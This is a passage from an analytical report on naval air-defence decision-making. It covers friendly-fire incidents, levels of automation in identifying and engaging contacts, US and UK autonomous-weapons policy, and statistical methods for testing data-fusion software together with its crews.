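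Backup can fail even when there are plenty of people to provide it. Stark's executive officer had the authority to intervene but did not know what was happening. The sailors on Sides had a better explanation of the contact but no effective way of getting it to Vincennes. On Vincennes, an officer suggested that the contact might be an airliner, and the captain acknowledged him, but nobody checked.

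Agreement among the crew was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Three other people on watch supported the report that the airliner was descending. Crowe noted that they might not have reached that conclusion independently, and they could easily have been repeating what they had heard on a shared voice circuit. A single altitude reading from a console would have been better evidence than all four reports.

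Crowe recommended that a senior air defence officer confirm any important report that changes the picture just as the captain is about to fire. That seems right, because reading one number takes a few seconds and the captain of Vincennes had at least 20 seconds after the first report of a descent.

Similar failures are common in simulators. Hutchins and Kowalski (1993), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, tallied 148 errors by ten teams in a mock-up of a cruiser's operations room. The most frequent error was losing the tactical picture, with 33 cases, 18 of them in a single scenario. In another 21 cases, the team did not act on something a member had said. In one scenario, team members repeatedly used a neutral aircraft's track number when they meant one they had declared hostile. The designers made the scenarios ambiguous on purpose, so these tests do not show how often such errors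 occur at sea, but they make it plausible that confusion over a track number played some part on Vincennes.

### Whether more automation would have helped

Vincennes is the best argument for relying more on the machine. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if the combat system had been his only source of tactical information. The computer had the right altitude and IFF code, and people introduced the errors in both. One automatic rule on the ship labelled aircraft "assumed enemy", but only above 55,000 feet and 1,150 knots, so it would not have applied to the airliner.

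Crowe replied that Aegis was not designed to identify aircraft types. Without the F-14 report, he argued, the contact would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain would have had to treat it in much the same way. That initial label reflected standing guidance in the Gulf to treat every track from Iran as an assumed enemy, and Crist moved to correct that guidance. A program following the same guidance would have applied the same label faster.

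On Stark, an automatic alert could have pointed out the turn two minutes before the first launch. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* quotes Sharp's conclusion that the combat system could have defended the ship "if properly employed". But the crew left the close-in gun on standby throughout the attack, so its automation could not help them.

Of the three incidents, Gettysburg provides the strongest argument against more automation. Its crew already depended on automatic identification and shared tracks, and wrongly believed that both were working. A system that fired by itself on the same data could have made the same mistake, and people would have had even less chance to object. Better software could still have helped by testing the IFF against aircraft known to be friendly and warning the crew when replies stopped.

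Together, the three cases support automation that checks what people report and monitors its own condition much more strongly than they support automation that takes over the decision to fire.

The three incidents also cannot show how often these systems work, because they were chosen as cases where something went wrong. The number of incidents depends heavily on how much fighting there is. Orloff (1999), in *Analysis of Fratricide in United States Naval Surface and Submarine Forces*, cites an earlier count in which the three-month Okinawa campaign produced 42 per cent of the US Navy's friendly-fire incidents in the Second World War. The front-line forces had three years of combat experience by then, so inexperience is a poor explanation.

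The Houthis had tried to attack the Navy in the Red Sea more than 200 times by the night of the Gettysburg shootdown. An error rate would compare the number of friendly and civil aircraft that crews misidentified with the total they tracked, so dividing one shootdown by 200 attacks would not give one. The misidentifications would have to include those that someone corrected before anyone fired, which accident investigations do not count.

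## How much the system may decide without a person

Nobody has a reliable error rate for a crew and its combat system working together, so a navy can't simply give each decision to whichever of the two makes fewer mistakes. It has to consider what each decision involves and how much time there is to make it. This includes decisions made before the order to fire, because a system that needs an officer's agreement to fire may already have classified the target by itself.

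### Four stages to automate separately

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages, each of which designers can automate to a different level. At the lowest level, a person does everything. At successively higher levels, the computer suggests an action, acts if the person approves, or acts unless the person objects in time. At the highest level, it acts without involving anyone.

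| Stage | Mostly done by people | Mostly automated |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | An operator chooses where the radar looks and which contacts to query by IFF | The system schedules its own searches and queries |
| Identifying | An officer weighs the evidence and assigns a label | The software joins the reports and assigns the label |
| Recommending | Officers agree on which contact to deal with first, and how | The software ranks the contacts and proposes a weapon |
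| Firing | A person gives the order and turns a key | The system fires by itself |

Designers using the model judge a level of automation mainly by how it affects people's workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and skills. They then consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a mistake would do. Firing needs the most caution because a mistake would do the most harm. Gathering data needs the least, although automatic control of where a radar searches also determines what the crew won't see.

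Some researchers doubt that such models predict much. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that the models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The stages are still useful as a checklist of who does what. They also make it easier to see a weakness in an arrangement Chalmers sketched for Canada's frigates, which had five modes, from fully manual to fully independent. If a crew selects the mode for the whole system, a captain who wants faster identification also has to accept more automatic firing.

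### Approving only the last step

Suppose the software identifies contacts by itself and an officer approves each shot. The screen shows "missile, closing, no IFF reply". If the officer has no other evidence and approves every such recommendation, the ship will fire at the wrong contact as often as the software misidentifies one. The crew could truthfully report that an officer approved every shot, even though the officer's approval prevented no mistakes.

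Something similar happened on Gettysburg, where people decided to fire but didn't know that the IFF equipment they relied on had failed. Independent evidence would make the approval a real check, but only if the officer had time to use it.

### An illustrative time budget

The figures in this example are invented. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, detected 24 kilometres away, reaches the ship in 80 seconds. The system takes 10 seconds to form a track and the ship's interceptor takes 20 seconds to reach the missile, which leaves 50 seconds for identification, checking and the order to fire.

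| | Missile detected at 24 km | Missile detected at 12 km | Slow aircraft detected at 37 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 300 m/s | 300 m/s | 62 m/s (120 knots) |
| Time to reach the ship | 80 s | 40 s | 600 s |
| Forming a track | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| Interceptor's flight | 20 s | 20 s | 20 s |
| Left for people | 50 s | 10 s | 570 s |

Halving the detection range cuts the time for people by four fifths, because the other two steps take as long as before. Even the 50 seconds is an overestimate, because it assumes that the interceptor leaves at the last moment and meets the missile at the ship. Stopping the missile three kilometres away would leave people 10 seconds less.

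*A Closed-Loop Adaptive System for Command and Control* (De Greef and Arciszewski, 2007) describes a Dutch trial in which a naval warfare officer worked through three simulated scenarios. When the combat system had new evidence that conflicted with the officer's view of a contact, the officer took an average of 32.9 seconds to respond. That is about two thirds of the 50 seconds and more than three times the 10. The figure comes from one officer, and a crew expecting a missile would probably react faster, because not all the signals in the trial were urgent. Even so, a careful check within 10 seconds looks unrealistic.

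The slow aircraft may be flown by a lost private pilot, a smuggler or an attacker, and its speed does little to show which. The crew has nine and a half minutes to find out more, so lack of time does not justify letting the system fire by itself.

The crew has to identify a contact before it knows how much time it has. Gettysburg's crew mistook friendly jets for anti-ship missiles. An error like this does further harm by making the crew think there is no time to check the identification.

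### Approval, veto and rules set in advance

Chalmers describes two ways for an officer to keep the final say. The system can act only if the officer agrees, or it can act unless the officer vetoes the action. The two differ only when the officer doesn't respond, in which case the first system does nothing and the second acts.

Suppose the software recommends engaging 100 contacts, and the officer is too busy to answer in time for 20 of them. If approval is required, the ship engages none of the 20. If the officer only has a veto, it engages them all. Assuming the 20 are a typical mix, the results are:

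| What the 100 contacts are | If approval is required | If the officer has a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy attack: 90 attackers, 10 harmless | 18 attackers go unengaged | The ship fires at 2 harmless contacts |
| Tense patrol: 10 attackers, 90 harmless | 2 attackers go unengaged | The ship fires at 18 harmless contacts |

Letting the system act unless an officer vetoes it might save the ship in a heavy attack but would be reckless on patrol. The length of the veto period matters too. An officer who takes 33 seconds on average will rarely manage to veto within 10 seconds, which makes the system effectively automatic.

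Chalmers suggests that the system could also make a particular type of decision on an officer's behalf, under conditions the officer has already approved. This lets a captain judge the conditions in advance, when there is time to think, take legal advice and test them on recorded traffic.

The drawback is that the captain is judging a description of a contact rather than the contact itself. For example, the rule "engage anything that closes faster than 250 metres a second and does not answer IFF" covers the missile in the time budget. But the unknown aircraft from earlier sections flies at 480 knots, or 247 metres a second, so a 10-knot tailwind would put it over the limit. If it were an airliner with a broken transponder, the system would fire at it. A height condition would help in that case, but only if someone thought to include it. Such a rule should also expire after a set time and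 switch off if the ship's IFF seems to have failed.

### Automation that takes over under load

Adaptive automation gives the machine more work when the crew is overloaded and returns that work to the crew when things are quiet. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, developed a version for warships.

*Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, by De Greef and Arciszewski, describes a design in which the officer and the machine each keep their own view of every contact. It has four levels of automation. At "advice", the officer can look up the machine's view. At "consent", the machine also alerts the officer when the two views differ. The name "consent" is misleading, since the officer isn't consenting to anything. At "veto", the machine acts on its own view but notifies the officer, who can intervene. At "system", it takes over the task entirely. The level can vary by task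 and by contact, so the machine could identify distant airliners while the officer handles everything nearby.

The system can help the officer in two ways. It acts as a safety net for single contacts, for instance when a contact is still unidentified at a critical distance from the ship. When the officer is overloaded, it also takes over the contacts that he or she least needs to follow personally.

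Detecting the overload is the hard part. TNO first tried using response times. For the officer who averaged 32.9 seconds, the trigger was an average above 35.9 seconds. In one scenario the officer was slower than the model's normal range on 7 of 21 signals and faster on 12, so a single response was weak evidence of overload. Response times also reveal an overload only after it has begun. De Greef and Arciszewski therefore added the number of disagreements between the two views, the number of contacts, and how many of those contacts were unknown, suspect or hostile.

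Two experiments tested whether these measures track workload. In the first, 18 students handled simulated scenarios with 9, 19 and 34 contacts, of which 1, 7 and 16 behaved with hostile intent. The students rated their workload significantly higher with each larger scenario, which is unsurprising because the scenarios differed so much.

The participants in the second experiment were four warfare officers and four assistants from the Dutch navy. In smuggling scenarios, which contained more ambiguous contacts than conventional warfare ones, they left more contacts waiting for a first label and responded more slowly, but did not report a higher workload. They had apparently kept their workload comfortable by concentrating on a smaller area around the ship and leaving other contacts unidentified. One admitted that his workload rating should have been at the maximum for much of the time, because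 he hadn't finished the work.

The statistics are weaker than they look, because several of the tests have about 154 degrees of freedom from only eight people and so seem to treat successive moments of the same run as independent evidence. But the behaviour is believable, and it means a system that waits for an officer to report an overload may wait too long.

The eight participants also worked with and without the adaptive system. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model*, which seems to cover the same trial, reports a 60 per cent gain in efficiency overall, 65 per cent in the more complicated scenarios, and no negative side effects. A gain in efficiency doesn't establish accuracy, since software can clear a backlog of contacts quickly by labelling some of them wrongly. A trial of eight people in scenarios of about 20 minutes is also too small and too short to rule out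 complacency or loss of skill, which may take months to develop.

Chalmers is also concerned that officers have to keep up with who is doing what as the division of work changes. Another concern is that people who have left the work to the automation lose track of the situation, so they are badly placed to take over if it fails. The automation could fail just when officers are overloaded, because the same confusing conditions may cause both.

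TNO's working agreements partly address how much the system may decide. In *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System*, Arciszewski, De Greef and Van Delft (2009) propose that users set upper and lower limits on the automation in advance, so that the machine can't take on responsibility nobody meant to give it. A captain could let the software label contacts when the workload is high but never let it fire. This seems the right way to use adaptive automation, though someone would still need to review the labels assigned during the busiest minutes before anyone acted on them.

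### Delegating more in a saturation attack

A saturation attack sends more missiles at a ship than its crew can deal with one at a time. Suppose eight arrive together and the crew has the same 50 seconds. If an officer needs 10 seconds to approve each engagement, the ship engages five and the other three get through. Training cannot close a gap that size, and a navy that insists on individual approval accepts that its own sailors will die as a result. Most of the usual reasons for hesitating are also weaker here, since eight fast objects converging on a warship are unlikely to be airliners.

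This is a good argument against requiring a person to approve each shot, but it doesn't justify leaving people out of the decision entirely. An officer can use the same 10 seconds to approve automatic defence against the whole group, limited to one direction and two minutes.

The danger is that one decision then covers every contact in the group, including any that don't belong there. Trackers tend to merge and swap tracks in crowded skies, and a carrier group under attack will probably have its own fighters in the air. An automatic mode should therefore hold fire on any contact that even one source has reported as friendly, until a person decides. On Gettysburg, someone on the carrier group's staff saw friendly tracks on one of the supposed missiles just after the ship fired, so this rule might have prevented a shot if the ship's own system held the same tracks. But the rule would also delay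 fire on a real missile that the software had wrongly matched to a friendly track.

### Keeping identification with people

The case for leaving identification to people is that they can use information the software lacks, such as the context that Canadian crews relied on. A wrong label also affects every later stage, so a person does more good by checking the identity than by approving the shot. COMDAT's operating concept kept the human check on identity.

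But people can also introduce errors, as they did on Vincennes. When officers in the Dutch experiment were busy, contacts that the software did not label often went unlabelled, and an attacker could be among the contacts nobody had looked at.

The two arguments are more compatible than they seem. Software can give every contact a provisional label, which is much better than leaving it unexamined. When a contact is slow enough to allow it, a person should still confirm a "hostile" label from a second source before the ship uses force. There is nearly always time to do this for the slow aircraft. The missile detected at 12 kilometres leaves too little time, so the ship has to rely on rules the captain approved earlier.

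### What American policy requires

Current US policy permits nearly all of these arrangements. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09), issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

That phrase requires less than it seems to. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. The directive does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each engagement. A Pentagon official nevertheless told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The Congressional Research Service's reading is more reliable on what the directive permits.

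Some of the requirements would help a watch officer directly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, and testing must include realistic conditions and opponents who adapt. New autonomous weapons normally also need approval from senior officials, but the directive exempts supervised systems that defend a crewed ship against time-critical or saturation attacks by engaging objects rather than people. This exemption covers much of a warship's missile defence. Human Rights Watch (2023) has criticised the policy more broadly and wants transparent reviews and limits on waivers.

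On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the memorandum also requires yearly reviews of the directive for the first time. Its aim, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) warned that a revision would carry risks if it shortened testing or limited human judgement. The deadline passed in early September, but the January 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

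A US Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would write the existing standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. But NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine foresees a move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The revision also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas, and calls for ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them.

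### British policy and international talks

Britain's 2022 policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It allows people to exercise control either by supervising in real time or by setting the system's limits beforehand, so rules a captain sets in advance could count as control.

Countries have been discussing autonomous weapons for years under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty's group of experts had a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference scheduled for November 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, which is a basic obstacle to an agreement. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions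 Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) sees the lack of agreement on what the term means as a critical gap in the US debate too.

### Software that only advises

Most of these rules concern weapons, while a fusion program produces a tactical picture. Directive 3000.09 applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. A weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if its software tracks, identifies and prioritises targets, as long as an operator selects which ones to engage. Fusion software built into a ship's weapon control system could fall within the directive as part of the weapon. The same software on a separate console, with an officer reading its labels aloud, probably would not, although the officer would depend on it just as much.

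British policy covers this case more clearly. A 2024 Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, applies to AI throughout defence, not only in weapons. It should therefore cover a learned classifier that only advises, but a conventional tracker with the same influence on the label may not count as AI.

CSIS proposes treating the software that leads from detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right. This would close the gap, but it could also cover almost every program in the operations room, including the one that forms tracks. A narrower test would be whether anyone checks a program's output against independent evidence before the ship uses force. If nobody does, the program is in effect choosing the target and should meet the same standards as the weapon.

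## Specifying and testing a fusion system and its crew

To hold fusion software to the same standards as a weapon, a navy must specify what the software should do and then test whether it does. In the late 1980s, British researchers were preparing a rule-based program for trials at sea, but there was no settled method for specifying or testing such programs.

### The Technology Demonstrator System

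The Admiralty Research Establishment, which did research for the Royal Navy, was doing laboratory work on all four British functions, from data fusion to planning. *Towards knowledge-based naval command systems* (Byrne, Miles and Lakin, 1989) discusses combining the laboratory programs in one prototype and taking part of it to sea. The sea-going part, the Technology Demonstrator System, used rules and a blackboard to fuse data. The establishment hoped to demonstrate data fusion in 1991. It estimated that a future system would need to handle about 100 track reports a second.

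In October 1989, three British companies began Sanderling, a six-month study to plan £7 million of further research for the establishment and the US missile defence programme. In the study's technical report, researchers from the companies ranked the methods that needed work before rule-based systems could enter service at sea. Verification and validation, which means checking that software meets its specification and is satisfactory for its intended use, shared first place with maintenance of the rules. The researchers rated both as critical, meaning that deployment could not succeed without more research on them.

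The study also called the problem of specifying such systems "of paramount importance", because a navy has to specify what it is buying. It ranked formal specification, which uses mathematical notation, joint last with machine learning. These judgements are compatible because the study rated the mathematical methods as low in feasibility and slow to pay off, and covered other ways of writing a specification under validation. Jenkins and Kennedy, who wrote the study's summary, gave development methods as a whole medium priority, below better ways of representing knowledge. That seems low for work that the technical report rated as critical to deployment.

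Jenkins and Kennedy also outlined projects to support the sea trials. One would develop measures of the system's performance, another would study how operators interacted with it, and a third would check whether operators understood its display. The trials were due to start shortly, so they could have begun before the performance measures were agreed. The trial results do not appear to be public, and it is unclear how well the system worked or whether it helped its operators.

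### Why "correct" is hard to specify

Eyles and Westgarth (1991), in *The specification of a submarine data fusion system*, noted that many fusion techniques were available and that technology was not limiting progress.

Developers usually built rule-based programs as a series of prototypes, starting from a vague idea of what users wanted. The Sanderling researchers observed that a system's existing behaviour often became the definition of what it should do. Testing against such a specification cannot expose the prototype's mistakes. If the prototype labels every aircraft that fails to answer IFF as hostile, the finished program will pass its test by doing the same.

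Uncertainty also limits which requirements a system can meet. In the earlier example with two aircraft and one bearing, the evidence gave a probability of 0.82 that aircraft A carried the emitter. Software that reports 0.82 is correct even if the emitter turns out to be on aircraft B. Over many such cases, a perfect program that had to name one aircraft would be wrong 18 per cent of the time, so no program could meet a requirement to "identify the emitter correctly" with those sensors.

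A better specification would set separate requirements for the software's reasoning and its results. Testers can check the reasoning by giving the software known evidence and comparing its answer with one calculated independently. They can check the results by counting how often its answers match the truth and testing whether its probabilities are calibrated. The requirement for results also has to limit how many contacts the software may leave undecided, because a program could otherwise avoid failing for wrong identifications by labeling every contact "unknown".

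Adding a rule can also change the effect of existing ones. A program might have a well-tested rule that changes "suspect" to "hostile" when a contact comes within 20 miles. A developer then adds a rule, which looks sensible, that any contact with a military radar signal is suspect. If the software wrongly attributes a fighter's signal to a nearby airliner, the new rule makes the airliner suspect and the old one makes it hostile at 20 miles. The old rule is unchanged, but it now has an effect its author never intended. The Sanderling researchers warned that adding one rule can cause a dramatic change in performance.

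Testing every combination of inputs quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. A program with 20 yes-or-no inputs has about a million combinations, which would take 12 days to test at one a second. With 40 inputs, the same test would take about 35,000 years. Tools can search the rules for contradictions, duplicates and gaps, but rules can be consistent with each other and still be wrong.

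### Measuring the picture

Testers who know where every aircraft really was can measure the picture separately from the crew. Consider an invented test with 50 aircraft, in which the software displays 52 tracks:

| Error | Number |
|---|---|
| Aircraft with no track | 3 |
| Duplicate tracks | 2 |
| False tracks, with no aircraft behind them | 3 |
| Tracked aircraft with the wrong identity | 4 |

The total is only two off the true count, even though the picture contains 12 errors, because the missed aircraft partly cancel out the duplicates and false tracks. Testers therefore need to report each kind of error separately.

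Testers need a rule for deciding which track represents which aircraft. If a track lies two miles from the nearest aircraft, a tester could count it as one inaccurate track, or as a missed aircraft and a false track. Changing the maximum distance allowed for a match can change the score even when the software stays the same.

An average is not enough to describe a system's delay, because it can hide one long delay. If 46 aircraft appear on the screen after five seconds and a 47th takes two minutes, the average is about seven seconds, but the crew could lose much of the time it has to identify the last aircraft.

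### Measuring the crew with the system

A crew can make bad decisions from a good picture or correct a poor one. Testers therefore also have to count the errors the crew catches and introduces, and measure how long its corrections take.

Suppose the software mislabels 20 of 200 contacts. The crew corrects 15 of these but changes ten correct labels to wrong ones, which leaves 15 errors. A report that the crew caught 75 per cent of the software's mistakes would be true, but the crew has reduced the total by only a quarter. If five of the corrections came too late to affect a decision, and the crew had already made its own ten mistakes, 20 labels would have been wrong when decisions were made, the same number as with the software alone.

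The same crew also has to do the task without the software, since they might have made only 12 errors unaided. Errors should be weighted by seriousness, because labelling an airliner hostile is far worse than confusing two kinds of fishing boat.

Matthews and colleagues cite earlier work for Canada's defence department which concluded that process measures are better for diagnosis than outcome measures. If a simulated ship survives an attack, the outcome does not show whether the crew identified the missile correctly or was lucky with a decoy. Timing each step, from first detection to identification, shows where the crew lost time.

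Public accounts of recent trials give few of these measures. The published figures for SensorMAX, the US Navy's submarine-detection system, cover workload and detection time. A navy deciding whether to rely on the system would also need to know how often it mislabelled a sound and how often the crew noticed the mistake.

### COMDAT's baseline from training records

Canada's COMDAT project planned to measure how well frigate crews performed with their existing system, so that researchers could later compare them with crews using fusion software. Matthews and colleagues describe how the plan was scaled back.

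The researchers considered two simulators. One was cheap to run and suited individuals or small teams, but it could not properly replay and analyse what a team had done. The other could hold a full operations room team, but the navy needed it for training, and a trial would have required many extra staff. They decided instead to use recordings of exercises that crews were doing anyway.

Using training exercises placed no extra burden on the navy and let the researchers study complete teams at work, but they could not control the events. Instructors changed each exercise according to how the team was doing, so no two teams faced quite the same test. Nobody could interrupt to ask officers what they believed about a contact. Extracting the data was also slow. In a pilot study, three people took about 12 hours to process 75 minutes of an exercise. They identified 60 possible measures and produced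 examples with data for 19 of them.

The main study covered air and surface contacts:

| | Air | Surface |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of training records | 4 | 5 |
| Contacts analysed | 44 | 97 |
| Main measures or findings | Time to the first and later identifications, and to match ESM signals to tracks | Recognition times varied widely, and crews relied mainly on how contacts behaved |

The detailed times and error counts are classified, but Matthews and colleagues report the analysts' conclusion that fusion-based aids could have reduced most of the errors with aircraft and might have helped with those involving ships. The analysts based this judgement on recordings, and nobody ran the fusion software on the same contacts. Their conclusion also seems to conflict with the project's earlier finding that the planned algorithm would add almost nothing for single contacts. The records of surface contacts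 support the earlier finding, because crews recognised ships mainly by judging their behaviour, which the algorithm could not do.

Some of the recorded times also included travel time, because a crew often had to send a helicopter or another unit closer to a ship before recognising it. Software that combined the existing evidence faster would not shorten that travel.

The mix of contacts also limits the data. Of the 44 air contacts, 26 were labelled hostile, 15 assumed friend, two neutral and one suspect. The exercises tested whether crews were ready to fight, and provide very little evidence about how often a crew would mistake a neutral airliner for an attacker.

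### Why the contact rates were too low

The exercises were also too easy in one respect. Their designers set the number and pace of contacts so that a competent team would keep up, but people expect fusion software to help most when a team is overloaded.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Assume that a team needs 90 seconds to identify each contact and that software could cut this to 60. Over half an hour:

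| Pace of contacts | Waiting at the end, without software | Waiting at the end, with software |
|---|---|---|
| One every two minutes | 0 | 0 |
| One every minute | 10 | 0 |

At the slower pace, the software saves time but does not change how many contacts the team identifies. At the faster pace, it prevents a backlog of ten contacts, any of which could be an attacker. Testing only at the slower pace would understate the benefit. It would also understate the risk, because an overloaded team is less likely to notice when the software misidentifies a contact.

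Matthews and colleagues suggest building a computer model of the team from the baseline data, then increasing the pace in the model. This could help estimate when a backlog would form. It would be less reliable for predicting whether tired people start accepting everything on the screen, because the recordings include no tired teams.

### The crew trial that never took place

The project had also planned a proper trial in three steps. Researchers would first give the demonstrator short, simple scenarios to find out what it could do. Naval experts would then work through scenarios with it and develop a way of using it. Finally, complete crews would use it in real time while researchers recorded their performance. The project's emphasis changed, and the final step never happened.

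Many of the obstacles were practical. The demonstrator could not record the necessary data, and researchers could not easily change its settings for an experiment. They had no simple way to combine its tracks with those of the ship's ageing command system and keep the track numbers consistent. Crews would also have needed training in new procedures. Matthews and colleagues call the difficulties of a full-scale trial "almost insurmountable" and recommend that future projects plan their measurements before building a prototype.

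They also recommend testing early and cheaply with sketches, mock-ups and partly working screens. They expect these tests to deal with 90 to 95 per cent of human factors issues, leaving those such as trust, workload and task management for the real operating environment. The early tests are good for finding a confusing menu or an unreadable symbol. But the remaining 5 to 10 per cent of issues includes the conditions that determine whether an officer catches a wrong label, so a project that stops after these tests leaves a large part of human oversight untested.

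### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a navy wants fewer than one wrong identification in 1,000 contacts, and its first test produces none. The strength of that evidence depends on how many contacts the test included.

If the true error rate is p, the probability of getting through n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that would make a clean result only 5 per cent likely:

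(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For a small p, this gives:

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

This shortcut is close enough for about 30 trials or more. The table uses the exact formula:

| Trials without an error | 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 44 | 6.6% |
| 97 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first three rows match the numbers of neutral aircraft, all air contacts and surface contacts in the COMDAT records. The bounds show that a lot of doubt would have remained even if the crews had made no errors. The crews did make errors, so the bounds are not estimates of their performance. COMDAT averaged 11 air contacts per set of records, so it would take more than 270 sets to collect 3,000 air contacts.

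A good system can also fail a test that allows no errors. If its true error rate is one in 2,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 trials without an error. At one in 10,000, the chance is 74 per cent. Testers can allow one error if they run about 4,700 trials instead, but they have to choose that rule beforehand, because extending the test only after a failure would make it too easy to pass.

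The trials must also be independent. Running one recorded scenario 3,000 times through software that always gives the same answer counts as one trial. Similarly, 100 scenarios with 30 aircraft each may provide fewer than 3,000 independent trials. If a misaligned sensor would spoil all 30 identifications in a scenario, the evidence is closer to that from 100 trials, and the upper bound rises from 0.1 to 3 per cent.

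Finally, the bound applies only to the mixture of contacts in the test. If one airliner in 100 has a faulty transponder, 3,000 airliners will include about 30 of them. If the system makes no errors on those 30, the upper bound for that group is still nearly 10 per cent, even though the bound for all airliners is 0.1 per cent. Testers should therefore include many more of the rare, dangerous cases than a ship would normally meet, and report the results for those cases separately.

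### Simulations, recordings and planted faults

No single kind of test provides all the evidence a navy needs:

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Testers know the truth and can create rare events | The simulated world may share the software's mistaken assumptions |
| Recorded sensor data | It contains real clutter, gaps and equipment faults | Testers may not know the truth, and contacts cannot react to the crew |
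| Live exercise | People, equipment and communications all interact | It is expensive and provides few contacts |
| Planted faults | Testers can observe many chances to catch an error | Faults may be more frequent or more obvious than in service |

Recordings are suitable for testing the tracker, especially if the aircraft carried equipment that logged their true positions. They are less suitable for testing a crew, because a recorded aircraft cannot respond to a warning. If an officer issues one and the aircraft carries on, the officer may conclude that it is hostile.

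Testers plant a fault by changing the picture in a simulator, for instance by swapping the labels of two aircraft that have just crossed. They then record whether anyone notices, what evidence that person checks and how long the correction takes. Waiting for natural errors would take too long with good software. At one error in 1,000 contacts, a crew would have to handle about 100,000 contacts to encounter 100 errors.

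Planted faults can also reduce the number of trials needed. If the software mislabels fewer than one contact in 100, and the crew misses fewer than one wrong label in ten, fewer than one contact in 1,000 should end up wrong, not counting errors the crew introduces. If the software labelled about 300 contacts without error and the crew caught all of 30 planted faults, the tests would support each figure with about 95 per cent confidence, although confidence that both are right would be somewhat lower.

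This saving depends on the planted faults being typical of real ones. A crew might catch nearly every duplicate track but only half of the swapped labels. If most of the software's real errors are swaps, the combined rate will be closer to one in 200 than one in 1,000. People are also more alert when they expect faults, so the test will probably overestimate how many they would catch after weeks of correct answers. Long, uneventful sessions with occasional faults would be more realistic but take more of the crew's time.

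### Testing again after an update

A test result applies to one version of the software. The Sanderling researchers expected some rules to change quickly as tactics changed, and libraries of ships to change more slowly. Learned models can change even faster. In the SensorMAX trial, operators retrained a model in under five minutes.

The current US directive on autonomous weapons requires further testing when a system's operating state changes. But it sets no acceptable rate of wrong identifications, so each programme has to decide how much evidence is enough.

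After a small change, developers can run the old and new versions on the same stored cases and examine every difference, since repeating 3,000 fresh trials each time would be impractical. If an update changes 12 labels out of 3,000, an expert can review all 12 in an afternoon. The stored cases should include past accidents, cases that expose known weaknesses, and contacts that would be especially dangerous to mislabel.

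A clean result on those cases is weaker evidence once developers have used them to fix errors. If developers find five errors, fix them and run the same cases again, a clean second run shows that they fixed five known errors. It does not put a new upper bound of 0.1 per cent on the error rate. For that, they need a separate set of cases that they never use for development, and they have to replace it once they have learned what is in it.

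An urgent update may have to go to sea before that larger test is complete. The crew could run the new version alongside the old one, letting the new version suggest labels but not change them. An officer can check the original reports when the two versions disagree, but will get no such warning if both repeat an error that the update did not fix.
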